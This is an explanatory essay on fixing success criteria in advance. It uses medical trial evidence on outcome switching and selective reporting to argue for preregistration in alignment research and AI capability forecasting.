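# Setting Success Criteria in Advance for Alignment Research and AI Capability Forecasts

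## How a result is inflated when success is defined afterwards

Pre-specification means fixing what will count as success or failure before anyone knows the result. Medicine has done this the longest. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers record what a trial will measure, opened in 2000. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would consider a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first participant. Psychologists adopted the practice later, partly because of a 2015 project that repeated a set of published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) retells this history and argues that AI researchers should not wait for a crisis of their own.

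Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, claim that a method works. Forecasters claim that AI will be able to do a certain thing by a certain date. Both can decide what their claim means before or after they see the result, and deciding afterwards can inflate the result.

Suppose a lab trains a language model with a new method meant to make it deceive users less, and announces that the method "works". The lab ran five tests: a quiz on which the model could bluff, a coding exercise in which it could hide a failure, a role-played sales call, questions about its own earlier answers, and a candour score from a second model. Deception fell by an eighth on the coding exercise, in the smaller of two models, straight after training, in the better of two runs. The announcement is true, but the lab has no evidence for a reader's impression that the method makes a large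 model lie less in general and permanently. If the lab can choose among five tests, and between two options each for how big a drop counts, which model to use, when to measure, and whether to report the better run or the average, "works" has 80 possible meanings.

The lab could have removed most of them by naming a primary outcome, the one measure that researchers agree in advance will decide whether a study succeeded. Doing so in an internal memo would be pre-specification. For preregistration, the researchers must also file a dated, unalterable record of their hypotheses, measures and analysis before they collect data. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that runs one of the main registries, describes preregistration as specifying a research plan in advance and submitting it to a registry.

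Outcome switching is reporting a different outcome from the registered one, or promoting, demoting, adding or dropping outcomes, without saying so. The lab would have done this if it had registered the quiz and then reported the coding exercise without disclosing the change. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that registered and published outcomes differ in about a third of medical trials. The paper adds that a discrepancy does not by itself establish bias, because much depends on when and why the researchers made the change and whether they disclosed it. Selective reporting is publishing some results and withholding others because of how they came out, as the lab would have done if it had registered nothing, run five tests and published only the one it liked. Forecasters guard against the same temptations with resolution criteria,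 the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, including which source to use and the deadline.

### The chance of a false success

Suppose the lab's method does nothing at all. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time (that probability is the p-value). So each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing. If the tests are independent of one another, the chance that all k of them correctly show nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, and the remainder is the chance of at least one false success:

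1 − 0.95^k

If a method has no effect and each outcome independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 23% with five outcomes, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. With fourteen or more outcomes, the method is more likely than not to appear to work on at least one.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) counts only false findings of benefit. A standard two-sided test at 5% splits its error equally between false findings of benefit and of harm, so the formula for the chance of at least one false finding of benefit in k independent tests becomes 1 − 0.975^k.

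| Independent outcomes | At least one false difference, either direction | At least one false improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |

Which column applies depends on which results the lab would have published. The middle column applies if the lab would also have published a surprising rise in deception. The last column applies if it would have published only a fall, unless it accepts a full 5% false-positive rate in that direction.

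All of the inflation comes from counting a trial as a success if it succeeds on any one outcome. Requiring success on every outcome does not raise the false-success rate, but it makes real effects easier to miss. In the FDA's example, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent outcomes, but only a 64% chance of detecting both.

Real outcomes are seldom independent, which lowers the rate of false success. Tests that always agree amount to a single test, so the rate stays at 5% however many the lab runs. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) examined an intermediate case by simulating 15,000 experiments in which the treatment had no effect. The simulated researcher could test either of two outcomes, correlated at 0.5, or their average. This produced a false success 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests.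 The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the false-success rate when outcomes rise and fall together.

That ceiling applies only to the freedom to choose an outcome, and researchers usually have other freedoms. Simmons and colleagues also let their researcher add ten observations per group if the first twenty gave no significant result, choose whether to adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions. No single freedom, including the choice of outcome, raised the false-positive rate above 13%, but all four together raised it to 61%.

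### The same arithmetic for a vague forecast

A loosely worded prediction gives its author several chances to be right. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five health outcomes, and then identifies the one that improved as the most relevant to the prediction.

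The forecast "AI will transform radiology by 2030" could mean that software reads most scans with no radiologist involved, that hospitals employ fewer radiologists, or that patients wait half as long for their results. Suppose each reading has a 40% chance of coming true, independently of the others. All three fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so a forecaster who can choose the reading afterwards can claim a hit 78% of the time. A hostile grader who insists on all three would concede a hit about 6% of the time, though the forecaster's skill is the same. Correlation between the readings reduces the advantage of choosing afterwards, and if all three always come true or fail together, the chance of a hit is 40%.

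Defining success afterwards inflates forecasts more easily than experiments. Testing at the 5% level keeps the chance of a false success on each outcome small, so it takes a fair number of outcomes to make the overall chance high. No similar convention limits the chance that each reading of a forecast comes true, so two or three readings are enough.

### What can move

Someone who defines success after seeing the results can adjust the measure, the threshold, the deadline, the system or population tested, and which attempts count.

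A researcher who names an outcome in advance can still change how it is measured afterwards. *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching* (Kahan and Jairath, 2018) reanalysed a trial of two blood-transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the upper gut. The main clinical outcome was "further bleeding", and three choices gave eight possible definitions of it. A researcher could count only bleeding that had stopped and restarted, or also bleeding that never stopped. A clinician's judgement from symptoms might be enough, or someone might have to see the bleeding directly. Counting could end when the patient left hospital or at day 28. The odds ratio, which is 1 when two policies do equally well, ranged from 0.94 (next to no evidence of a difference) to 0.23 (very strong evidence), and five of the eight results were statistically significant.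 This is one trial in one field, and Kahan and Jairath warn against generalising from it.

In that trial, the choice of deadline alone could determine whether the result was statistically significant. When both kinds of bleeding were counted, but only if someone had seen the bleeding, the p-value was 0.18 for the hospital stay and 0.002 at day 28.

Thresholds attract less attention because they look like technicalities. A depression trial might count the patients whose score on a rating scale falls by at least half, and a researcher who later lowers the threshold to 40% has changed what counts as success. Researchers also use thresholds to decide which data to discard. In roughly 30 psychology articles, Simmons and colleagues found different cut-offs for excluding responses as "too fast", including 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, all of them justifiable.

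*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials in medicine, asks researchers to state for every outcome what they measured, in what form they analysed it for each participant, how they summarised it for the group (including any cut-off), and at what time point. Stating these details fixes the measure, the threshold and the deadline, but a researcher can still change the population or the attempts without changing the definition of the outcome.

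Study populations do change between protocol and publication. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review that compared 52 trial protocols with the 75 resulting publications. The review found that 85% of the publications had modified the rules on who could take part, and 41% had added new ones. In AI research, the equivalent is often the choice of model. Vaccaro points out that a paper might present results from one company's model without mentioning that the researcher also tried two competitors' models.

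AI experiments are probably most vulnerable to inflated results when researchers choose afterwards which attempts to count. Vaccaro argues that committing in advance to three models and reporting all three is much stronger evidence than testing six and reporting the three that "worked". The same problem arises with prompts, random seeds and repeated tries after a refusal. Experiments on people take money and weeks of work, which limits the number of attempts. Another run on a language model takes seconds and costs pennies, and when Vaccaro tested one supposed bias in 2,430 defensible ways, the results ranged from a strong effect to its reverse. Forecasters can also inflate their record by publishing fifty predictions and later mentioning only the eight best, when the audience no longer remembers how many there were.

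### Why honest people do it

Researchers can inflate results this way without acting in bad faith. Simmons and colleagues attribute the problem to ambiguity about the right way to analyse data and a wish to find something. They showed that real data and legitimate statistics, truthfully reported, can support the impossible conclusion that listening to a song changes people's age. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then asked for their dates of birth. After adjustment for the age of each student's father, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

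Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was once it has happened, can inflate a result without anyone intending it. Nosek and colleagues write that researchers who have seen their results may misremember what the study was for, or sincerely believe they had predicted what they found. Forecasters rereading their own forecasts are similarly apt to think they meant whatever came true. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that a hypothesis fitted to the results afterwards is less likely to replicate whether or not the researcher meant to mislead.

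A result can be inflated even when the researcher remembers every analysis they ran. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem of multiple comparisons can arise when a researcher runs only one analysis. The researcher chooses a sensible analysis after looking at the data, but different data would have led them to choose a different one. k is therefore not 1, even though the researcher truthfully reports running one test. Nobody can know k, because that would require knowing what the researcher would have done with different data. The formula therefore shows the direction and rough size of the problem, but readers cannot use it to correct a result afterwards.

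### Exploration under its own name

Confirmatory work tests a claim that the researcher stated before seeing the data. Exploratory work searches data for claims worth testing. The Center for Open Science explains that exploratory researchers mainly want to avoid missing a real effect, while confirmatory researchers mainly want to avoid reporting a false one. Running five tests, trying a dozen prompts and following whatever looks odd is a good way to explore. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) notes that many important discoveries began with a pattern nobody had anticipated. *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox* (Mellor, Corker and Whaley) observes that forcing an open-ended question into a confirmatory design can waste a lot of time.

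The harm starts when a researcher presents an exploratory result as a confirmatory one. *Preregistration of exploratory research* (2020) objects to biomedical papers that claim to discover an effect and confirm it in the same experiment, since data that suggested a hypothesis cannot also test it. Researchers can solve this with little effort by labeling such findings as exploratory, so that readers can discount them accordingly and wait for new data.

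Jacobucci (2022) disputes so clean a division in *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory*. The paper separates two questions that people often treat as one, whether the researcher stated the hypothesis in advance and whether the researcher planned the analysis in advance. The invented lab, for example, predicted less deception before it trained anything, but it did not specify how it would judge whether deception had fallen. Planning every analysis is not enough either, because a researcher could register 100 tests, find five significant, and discuss only those five, which is about the number expected by chance.

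The lab can fix this fairly easily. It can report that one test in five showed a change, call the result exploratory, name the coding exercise as the primary outcome of a second study, and train fresh models to see whether the drop recurs. If the method is useless, there is a 5% chance that the second study will wrongly suggest it works.

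## How often medical trials change their outcomes, and what that does to the results

Reviewers check for switched outcomes by comparing what researchers planned with what they published. The plan is usually the registry entry, and sometimes the protocol, a longer document describing how the researchers will run the trial. Reviewers list the primary outcomes in the plan and in the paper, and check whether the researchers measured the same thing, in the same way, at the same point in the trial. They then search the paper for any mention of a change.

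Researchers can edit a registry entry at any time, but the main registries keep the old versions. The reviewer should use the last version from before the trial started, because the researchers may have altered a later one to fit their results.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pools 89 articles that compared registrations with publications, covering about 7,000 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimates how common most types of switch are. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each pooled average is. One paper can contain several types of switch.

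| Type of switch | What the researchers did | Estimated share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Left a registered primary outcome out of the paper | 6–12% |
| Added | Reported a primary outcome that they had not registered | 7–11% |
| Demoted | Reported a registered primary outcome as secondary | 6–10% |
| Promoted | Reported a registered secondary outcome as primary | 4–6% |
| Retimed | Assessed the outcome at a different time | 6–16% |
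| Remeasured | Changed the definition, instrument or form of analysis | No estimate |

In a trial of focused ultrasound for tremor, the researchers made several of these changes at once. They registered the severity of complications at the time of the procedure as their primary outcome. Their secondary outcome was effectiveness on a tremor rating scale, which they planned to follow for up to about 12 months. In the paper, the primary outcome was the change in a hand-tremor score, taken from that scale, after three months. The researchers had omitted the registered primary outcome, promoted the secondary one and changed its timing, so a trial registered mainly as a test of safety was published mainly as a test of benefit.

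Counts of each type of change are less reliable than the totals, because reviewers have to decide how to classify each change. In another trial, the registered primary outcome was sharpness of vision at six months, but the published one was how many participants became short-sighted within three years. The reviewers coded this as a change of timing, though it is arguably also a change of measure.

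### How common the changes are

*Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviews 27 studies that compared trials' registry entries with their published papers, typically for about 65 trials each. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes. The middle half of the studies found rates between 17% and 45%.

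Most of those studies covered a single specialty or a handful of journals. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) instead used a random sample of trial reports published from 2011 to 2015 in any field of medicine. Of the 389 trials in the sample whose researchers had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended, 130 (33%) had changed it. In 66 of the 130, the registered outcome was missing from the paper or no longer labelled as primary. Another 40 papers introduced a new primary outcome, 17 changed the timing, six demoted the registered outcome and one promoted a secondary outcome.

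The 2023 pooled estimate is similar, at 29% to 37% of studies, but it is not independent confirmation, because it includes nearly all the studies that Jones and colleagues had gathered. Rates also varied widely between articles, and the reviewers calculated that a new article of the same kind could be expected to find a rate anywhere from 10% to 68%. None of the characteristics they tested, including year of publication, clearly explained the variation.

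The rate of outcome switching in COVID-19 trials was towards the upper end of the range. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) examined drug trials reported up to May 2021. Of the 212 trials that identified a primary outcome in both the registry and the report, 104 (49%) had changed it. In 39 of these, the primary outcome was completely different. In 21, the researchers had kept the outcome but changed the time frame or the metric, for example by reporting patients' clinical status at day 15 instead of day 7. Only 16 of the 104 reports (15%) justified the change.

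Reviews from 2025 and 2026 show no clear improvement, though most are small and they count different things. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2025 study of 287 trials, 138 of which had suspected outcome reporting bias. Statistically significant outcomes in that study were more than three times as likely to be reported as non-significant ones. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a 2026 review of 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement, found that only 13 had been registered before they began. Four of the 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched the only one on the registry, which had not been changed.

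The problem extends beyond randomised trials. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias*, also from 2026, covers 42 interrupted time series studies, which track an outcome before and after a change such as a new health policy. At least one outcome differed between the protocol and the report in 31 of them (74%). That figure includes secondary outcomes, so it is not comparable with the rates for primary outcomes above.

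In *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026) instead compared the first and latest versions of the registry entries for 54 trials. In 26 of them (48%), they found a major change to a primary outcome, such as adding, removing or substantially redefining one. Fifty-one trials had at least one major or moderate change. The timing looks bad, because the trial researchers recorded changes during enrolment in only one of the 51. In 31 they recorded changes after they had finished collecting data on the primary outcome, and in 19 after they had published. In 46 of the 51, they didn't acknowledge the change in either the registry or the paper.

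These figures should be discounted somewhat, because the most common type of change was a clarification or a more specific definition, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately on how serious each change was. The dates show when the researchers edited the registry, but they may have made some of the decisions much earlier.

### Entries that are too late or too vague to check

The measured discrepancy rate depends heavily on which version of the registry entry reviewers compare with the paper. Jones and colleagues found a median rate of 41% across six studies that used outcomes registered before enrolment, and 26% across 18 studies that used whatever entry was current when the reviewers checked. They infer that researchers often edit the registry afterwards to match the paper, and they regard 41% as the more informative estimate. Such edits may help explain why *Consistency Between Clinical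 Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026), which compared papers with the final registry update, found a different primary outcome in only 8 of 45 trials (18%).

Late registration also hides switched outcomes. If researchers write the registry entry after seeing the results, it will match the paper no matter how many outcomes they tried. Of the 559 trials that Chen and colleagues checked against a registry, 92 were registered only after the trial was complete. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* (Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud, 2022) found that 49 of 101 trials were registered after their start date.

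Late registration is less suspect when the delay is short. Researchers registered 94 of the 251 COVID-19 trials late, but most of these were late by no more than 30 days. Starting quickly mattered during an outbreak, and a team that registers a week after enrolling its first patient is unlikely to know how the trial will turn out.

A vague registry entry could let a researcher pick the most favourable definition of an outcome without creating a visible discrepancy. For example, "further bleeding" is consistent with all eight of the definitions that Kahan and Jairath tested. In 18 of the studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed, researchers counted unclear or undefined primary outcomes and found them in a median of 15% of entries. Chen and colleagues set aside 74 trials for this reason.

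Vagueness can also lead a reviewer to mistake a harmless clarification for a switch. Pellat and colleagues avoided this by separately counting trials whose registered outcome was merely less precise than the published one. They found only three among their 101 trials, compared with 23 that had switched outcomes.

On balance, late and vague registry entries probably make switching look rarer than it is. Chen and colleagues' figure of about a third covers only the trials they could check. Of all 559 trials, only 259 (46%) had a clear primary outcome that was registered before the trial ended and later reported unchanged.

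The most reassuring result comes from a review, described by Prieto and colleagues, of 600 trials taken from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. The reviewers could assess only 123 of the trials, because they found neither a protocol nor a registry entry for the other 477. They judged that 110 of the 123 (89%) had no risk of bias from selective reporting of the primary outcome. However, the trials with good records may well be the ones with the most careful researchers.

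### Do the changes favour the researchers?

Frequent switching would do limited harm if researchers switched for reasons unrelated to their results. Some do have good reasons. Kapp and colleagues suggest that some trials needed new outcomes because doctors were learning about COVID-19 so quickly. In one of the sleep trials, the researchers said they had changed the primary outcome to correct an inconsistency they noticed before the analysis.

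Disorganisation probably accounts for some of the rest. Forbes and colleagues found that industry-funded trials had much lower odds of a major change to a primary outcome, and suggest that this is because companies have standard procedures and regulatory staff, and face inspections. The 2023 pooled analysis also found fewer discrepancies in industry-funded studies, although eight of the nine comparisons in Jones and colleagues' review showed no significant difference. If the desire for a profitable result were the main cause of switching, we would expect more of it in industry-funded trials.

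Reviewers have tried to test for bias by counting how many switches were favourable, which usually means that the switch brought in a statistically significant result, or removed or demoted a non-significant one. The pooled estimate is that 49% to 66% of discrepancies were favourable. Individual studies vary widely. Pellat and colleagues found that 6 of the 16 switches they could assess were favourable, while in a 2009 study cited by Prieto and colleagues, 19 of 23 were.

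Switching could be biased even if only around half of the switches helped the researchers' case, because many of the others made no difference to significance, for example when both the old and the new outcome were significant. To detect bias from these counts, a reviewer would also need to know how many switches turned a significant result into a non-significant one, which the headline percentages don't show. Reviewers also cannot classify a switch when the paper gives no result for the registered outcome. Jones and colleagues note that this affected as many as half of the trials in one study, and they think the true effect is probably larger than the counts suggest.

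Chen and colleagues compared the size of the reported benefit in the 100 trials that had changed their primary outcome and reported a usable result with that in 238 trials that had not changed it. They expressed each result as an odds ratio, arranged so that values below 1 favoured the treatment. On average, the odds ratio in the changed trials was 0.84 times that in the unchanged trials (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96), which they describe as a 16% larger effect. If a typical unchanged trial reported an odds ratio of 0.80, a typical changed one would report about 0.67.

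The finding is fragile, because leaving out trials that compared more than two groups raised the ratio to 0.96 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.11), which is close to no difference. Multi-group trials made up 31% of the trials that changed their outcomes and 18% of those that didn't, so they may account for much of the gap. Most of the other checks supported the main result, including one that adjusted for study design and funding.

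A more basic difficulty is that Chen and colleagues compared different trials. Researchers who change outcomes may also study different treatments or run less rigorous trials, and either could produce larger effects. Missing results could also distort the comparison. It left out 30 of the 130 changed trials and 21 of the 259 unchanged trials because their papers identified no primary outcome or gave too little information to calculate an odds ratio.

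The 2023 pooled analysis, however, found that studies with a discrepancy were no more likely to report significant results than studies without one, and if anything slightly less likely. This finding is based on only seven articles and 405 studies. It also doesn't establish whether switching outcomes made results look better, because that depends on what the same trials would have shown on their registered outcomes. If most of the trials that switched had failed on those outcomes, switching could have raised their rate of significant results to only about average.

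Readers could tell justified changes from suspicious ones if researchers disclosed them. A team that changed its outcome for a good reason, before seeing any results, can explain this in a sentence. But only 4% to 19% of studies with a discrepancy disclose it, according to the pooled estimate, and none of the 23 colorectal cancer trials that switched outcomes mentioned the change.

### Antidepressant trials, as the regulator saw them and as journals printed them

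The best evidence on which way changed outcomes shift the results comes from trials where someone outside the research team has the result for the original primary outcome. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the FDA in advance, including exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results those methods produce and give the FDA the raw data. The FDA therefore has the result of the planned analysis even if the company publishes a different result or none at all.

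*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used FDA files to check 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, meaning that the drug beat placebo on the primary outcome. Journals published 37 of these, all as positive. The other 36 trials were negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 3 were published as not positive, and 11 were published in papers that presented a positive result as if it were the main one. Nine of those 11 papers omitted the non-significant result on the planned primary outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable result.

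Selective publication and outcome switching each made the drugs look better, and the figures give a rough estimate of how much each contributed. The effect size is the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations, which lets researchers combine trials that used different depression scales.

| Evidence | Positive trials | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| All 74 trials, FDA results | 38 of 74 (51%) | 0.31 |
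| The 51 published trials, FDA results | 37 of 51 (73%) | 0.37 |
| The 51 published trials, journal results | 48 of 51 (94%) | 0.41 |

The difference between the first and second rows comes from unfavourable trials going unpublished. The second and third rows cover the same trials, so the difference between them comes from changes within the papers. Each step added about 21 percentage points to the apparent success rate. The apparent effect size rose by about a third overall, and non-publication contributed somewhat more to that rise than the changes within the papers did.

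This comparison avoids the main weakness of the registry studies, because each trial serves as its own control. Eleven trials that had not succeeded on their primary outcome were reported as positive when published, and no positive trial became negative. This pattern is hard to attribute to carelessness, since innocent changes should have produced at least a few errors in the other direction.

The study has limits. Few of the papers named a primary outcome, so Turner and colleagues treated the first drug–placebo comparison in the results section as the main finding. They also could not tell whether trials went unpublished because companies never submitted them or because journals rejected them. The trials all tested one class of drug, and roughly half of trials in that class fail to show a clear benefit. The findings may not apply to fields where most trials succeed, because researchers there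 have less to gain from switching outcomes.

Later antidepressant trials were reported more accurately. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged half of them positive, and all 15 of those were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 6 were never published and 7 (47%) were published as negative, up from about one in ten among the older drugs.

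The remaining two negative trials, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint paper that reported a positive result. The researchers had combined the trials and used a different method from the planned one for handling patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues pooled the results from the planned analysis, the difference from placebo was small and not significant (p = 0.27), so combining the trials would not have produced the positive result on its own. A reviewer who compared only the names of outcomes would have missed the change in analysis.

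For the four newer drugs, the average effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA files, so the inflation was half that for the older drugs. It disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses the FDA unambiguously approved. That check is likely to understate the problem, since the FDA decides which doses to approve partly by how well they did in the trials. The team found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs.

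Despite the objections about vague entries, late registration and legitimate changes, the case is fairly strong that undisclosed switching is common and has sometimes made failed trials look successful. There is still no reliable figure for how much it inflates results in general. Chen and colleagues' 16% and the antidepressant figures cannot be used to correct results in another field, because the inflation depends on how many trials fail and how freely researchers can change what they report.

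A single discrepancy does not prove bias, but if the researchers neither explain the change nor report the registered outcome, readers cannot tell whether the trial succeeded by its original standard. The published finding should count as exploratory until the researchers report the missing result.

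## Which remedies for outcome switching have worked

Researchers have documented outcome switching far better than they have tested the remedies for it. Most of the evidence comes from comparing studies that used a remedy with studies that did not, and researchers who accept stricter rules may differ in other ways. One sensible, low-effort remedy made no measurable difference in a randomised trial.

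The least demanding remedy is requiring researchers to file a registry entry. Journals can also check papers against the entry before or after publication, or ask for a detailed analysis plan. In the most demanding remedy, a journal makes its publication decision before anyone has the study's results.

### Compulsory registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded all of them, at more than $500,000 a year each. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published in 2000 or later (8%). All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

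Registration would produce this pattern if the earlier researchers had measured many outcomes and called the one with the best result primary. Seven of the 30 older papers named no primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, they could have presented about half of the registered trials as successes, which is close to the rate among the older trials.

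Other things also changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin considered several of them.

| Rival explanation | Evidence | Excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| Newer trials compared the drug with an effective treatment instead of a placebo | 60% of older trials and 64% of newer ones used a placebo | Largely |
| Companies were less involved | 23 of the 25 newer trials had industry money or free drugs, which should favour positive results | Largely, though few older papers disclosed industry ties |
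| Researchers ran newer trials more precisely | Precision should make real benefits easier to detect | Largely |
| Fewer promising drugs were available | All the treatments already had FDA approval | Partly |
| Routine care improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add | Heart patients did fare better over time | No |
| NHLBI took a larger part in designing trials | It was directly involved in nearly 80% of newer trials, while outside researchers initiated most of the older ones | No |

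Unpublished failures could also have inflated the older trials' success rate. Kaplan and Irvin found no publication for 10 of the 84 trials they looked up. But even if all ten had been failures from before 2000, that rate would still have been 17 out of 40.

Their tables also show a shift in what researchers measured. About half of the older trials used a stand-in for illness, such as blood pressure or artery width, as the primary outcome, compared with four of the 25 newer ones. Lowering blood pressure is easier than preventing deaths, so this shift could have reduced the share of trials showing a benefit. But that share also fell among the trials that counted deaths, strokes, heart attacks and similar events, from 7 of 14 older trials to 1 of 21 newer ones.

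A bigger problem is that a trial counted as "registered" if it had an entry at any time before publication. Eighteen of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so many of these teams must have registered an outcome after the trial had started. They may have been following a protocol they wrote years earlier. In that case, some of the effect credited to the registry is due to the protocol and NHLBI's supervision.

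Kaplan and Irvin decline to claim that registration caused the fall, and other evidence is mixed. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies of registration requirements. An unpublished 2015 study by Fang and Humphreys found no change in the pattern of p-values near the significance threshold after medical journals began to require registration. A 2022 study by Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced the tendency of drug trials to favour their sponsors. Registration probably helped, but nobody knows how much of the 49-point drop it explains. It didn't end outcome switching, since about a third of registered trials still change their primary outcome.

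### Letters to the journal after publication

A registry exposes outcome switching only if someone compares the published paper with the registry entry. For their *COMPare* project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper's outcomes with those in a protocol dated before the trial began or, if none was available, with those in the registry entry from before the trial began. When a paper did not disclose a difference, the team sent the journal a letter for publication that listed the discrepancies without commenting on motives.

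Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. That share is far above the usual third because the count includes secondary outcomes and undeclared additions. Only 13 trials (19%) left a planned primary outcome unreported. Across all 67, researchers reported 55% of planned secondary outcomes and added 365 outcomes without saying they were new.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
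|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, in print |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 online, 2 of them also in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 (40%) |

*The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to submit a letter and took an average of 150 days to publish one. The 58 letters led to only one formal correction of a trial's outcomes. The *BMJ* published that correction but did not correct another trial with similar problems. *Annals* corrected a statement that a trial's protocol was available on request, after the drug company told Goldacre's team that the protocol was confidential.

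All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing the CONSORT checklist, which requires authors to declare changed outcomes. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply. It and *JAMA* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per paper. The *New England Journal* also suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which Goldacre's team had found took between one and seven hours per trial.

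*JAMA* regarded errors in a registry entry as mainly a matter for the registry. The *Annals* editors published an unsigned critique that warned readers against relying on COMPare's assessments. The editors argued that registry entries were often vague or out of date, and said they relied mainly on protocols instead. Preferring protocols is reasonable in principle, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public pre-trial protocol.

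Twenty research teams replied to the 23 published letters. Goldacre and colleagues analysed the replies in a companion paper and judged that nearly all contained inaccurate or problematic statements. One team pointed out that 13 authors and 44 collaborators had spent almost a decade on their trial. Another said its outcomes matched a protocol that was not public, although the registry entry from the same time listed different outcomes.

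The trial researchers had a better argument about timing. A team that had compared drugs for resistant high blood pressure replied that it had fixed its outcomes before unblinding, when no one could yet see which patients had received which drug. This makes it much harder to pick a flattering outcome. Goldacre and colleagues still objected, correctly noting that CONSORT requires researchers to declare any change made after the trial starts. But their total of 58 includes undeclared changes of every kind, some of which could hardly have biased a result.

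Under the same rule, researchers may change an outcome as long as they say so and explain why. COMPare therefore counted a declared change as correct reporting and did not judge the reason. Goldacre and colleagues followed the rule themselves when they added two outcomes at the end of their study and stated in the paper that they had not planned them.

Many critics missed this point. An experienced trial researcher, commenting under Retraction Watch's interview with Goldacre, *Top journals give mixed response*, asked whether Alexander Fleming would have been in trouble for reporting the unplanned effects of penicillin mould. Goldacre replied that reporting additional outcomes is fine if the paper identifies them as additional.

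This account of who was right comes from the COMPare team, which was one side of the dispute. The team did, however, post all its coding online, where researchers and editors had good reason to look for mistakes, and it acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies. COMPare had no comparison group, so we cannot tell from it whether the letters made later papers more accurate. The team had hoped to continue monitoring the journals, but stopped because the workload was heavy and the journals rejected most of the letters.

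### Checks before publication

Journals could avoid much of this by checking a manuscript against the trial's registry record while the authors are still revising it. Peer reviewers seldom do so unprompted. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, a 2013 survey, found that only a third of 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial had examined its registered information. Most of the others said the registry record was difficult or inconvenient to reach. Of the reviewers who found a discrepancy, 89% mentioned it in their comments.

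The obvious remedy is to show reviewers what was registered. The PRE-REPORT trial, described in Jones, Adams and colleagues' *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, tested this at 13 medical journals in 2018 and 2019. All the journals began with their usual peer review, then switched in random order to sending reviewers a data sheet. The sheet gave the dates of registration and first enrolment, and the primary outcome on the registry when enrolment began. Reviewers did not know that a study was taking place.

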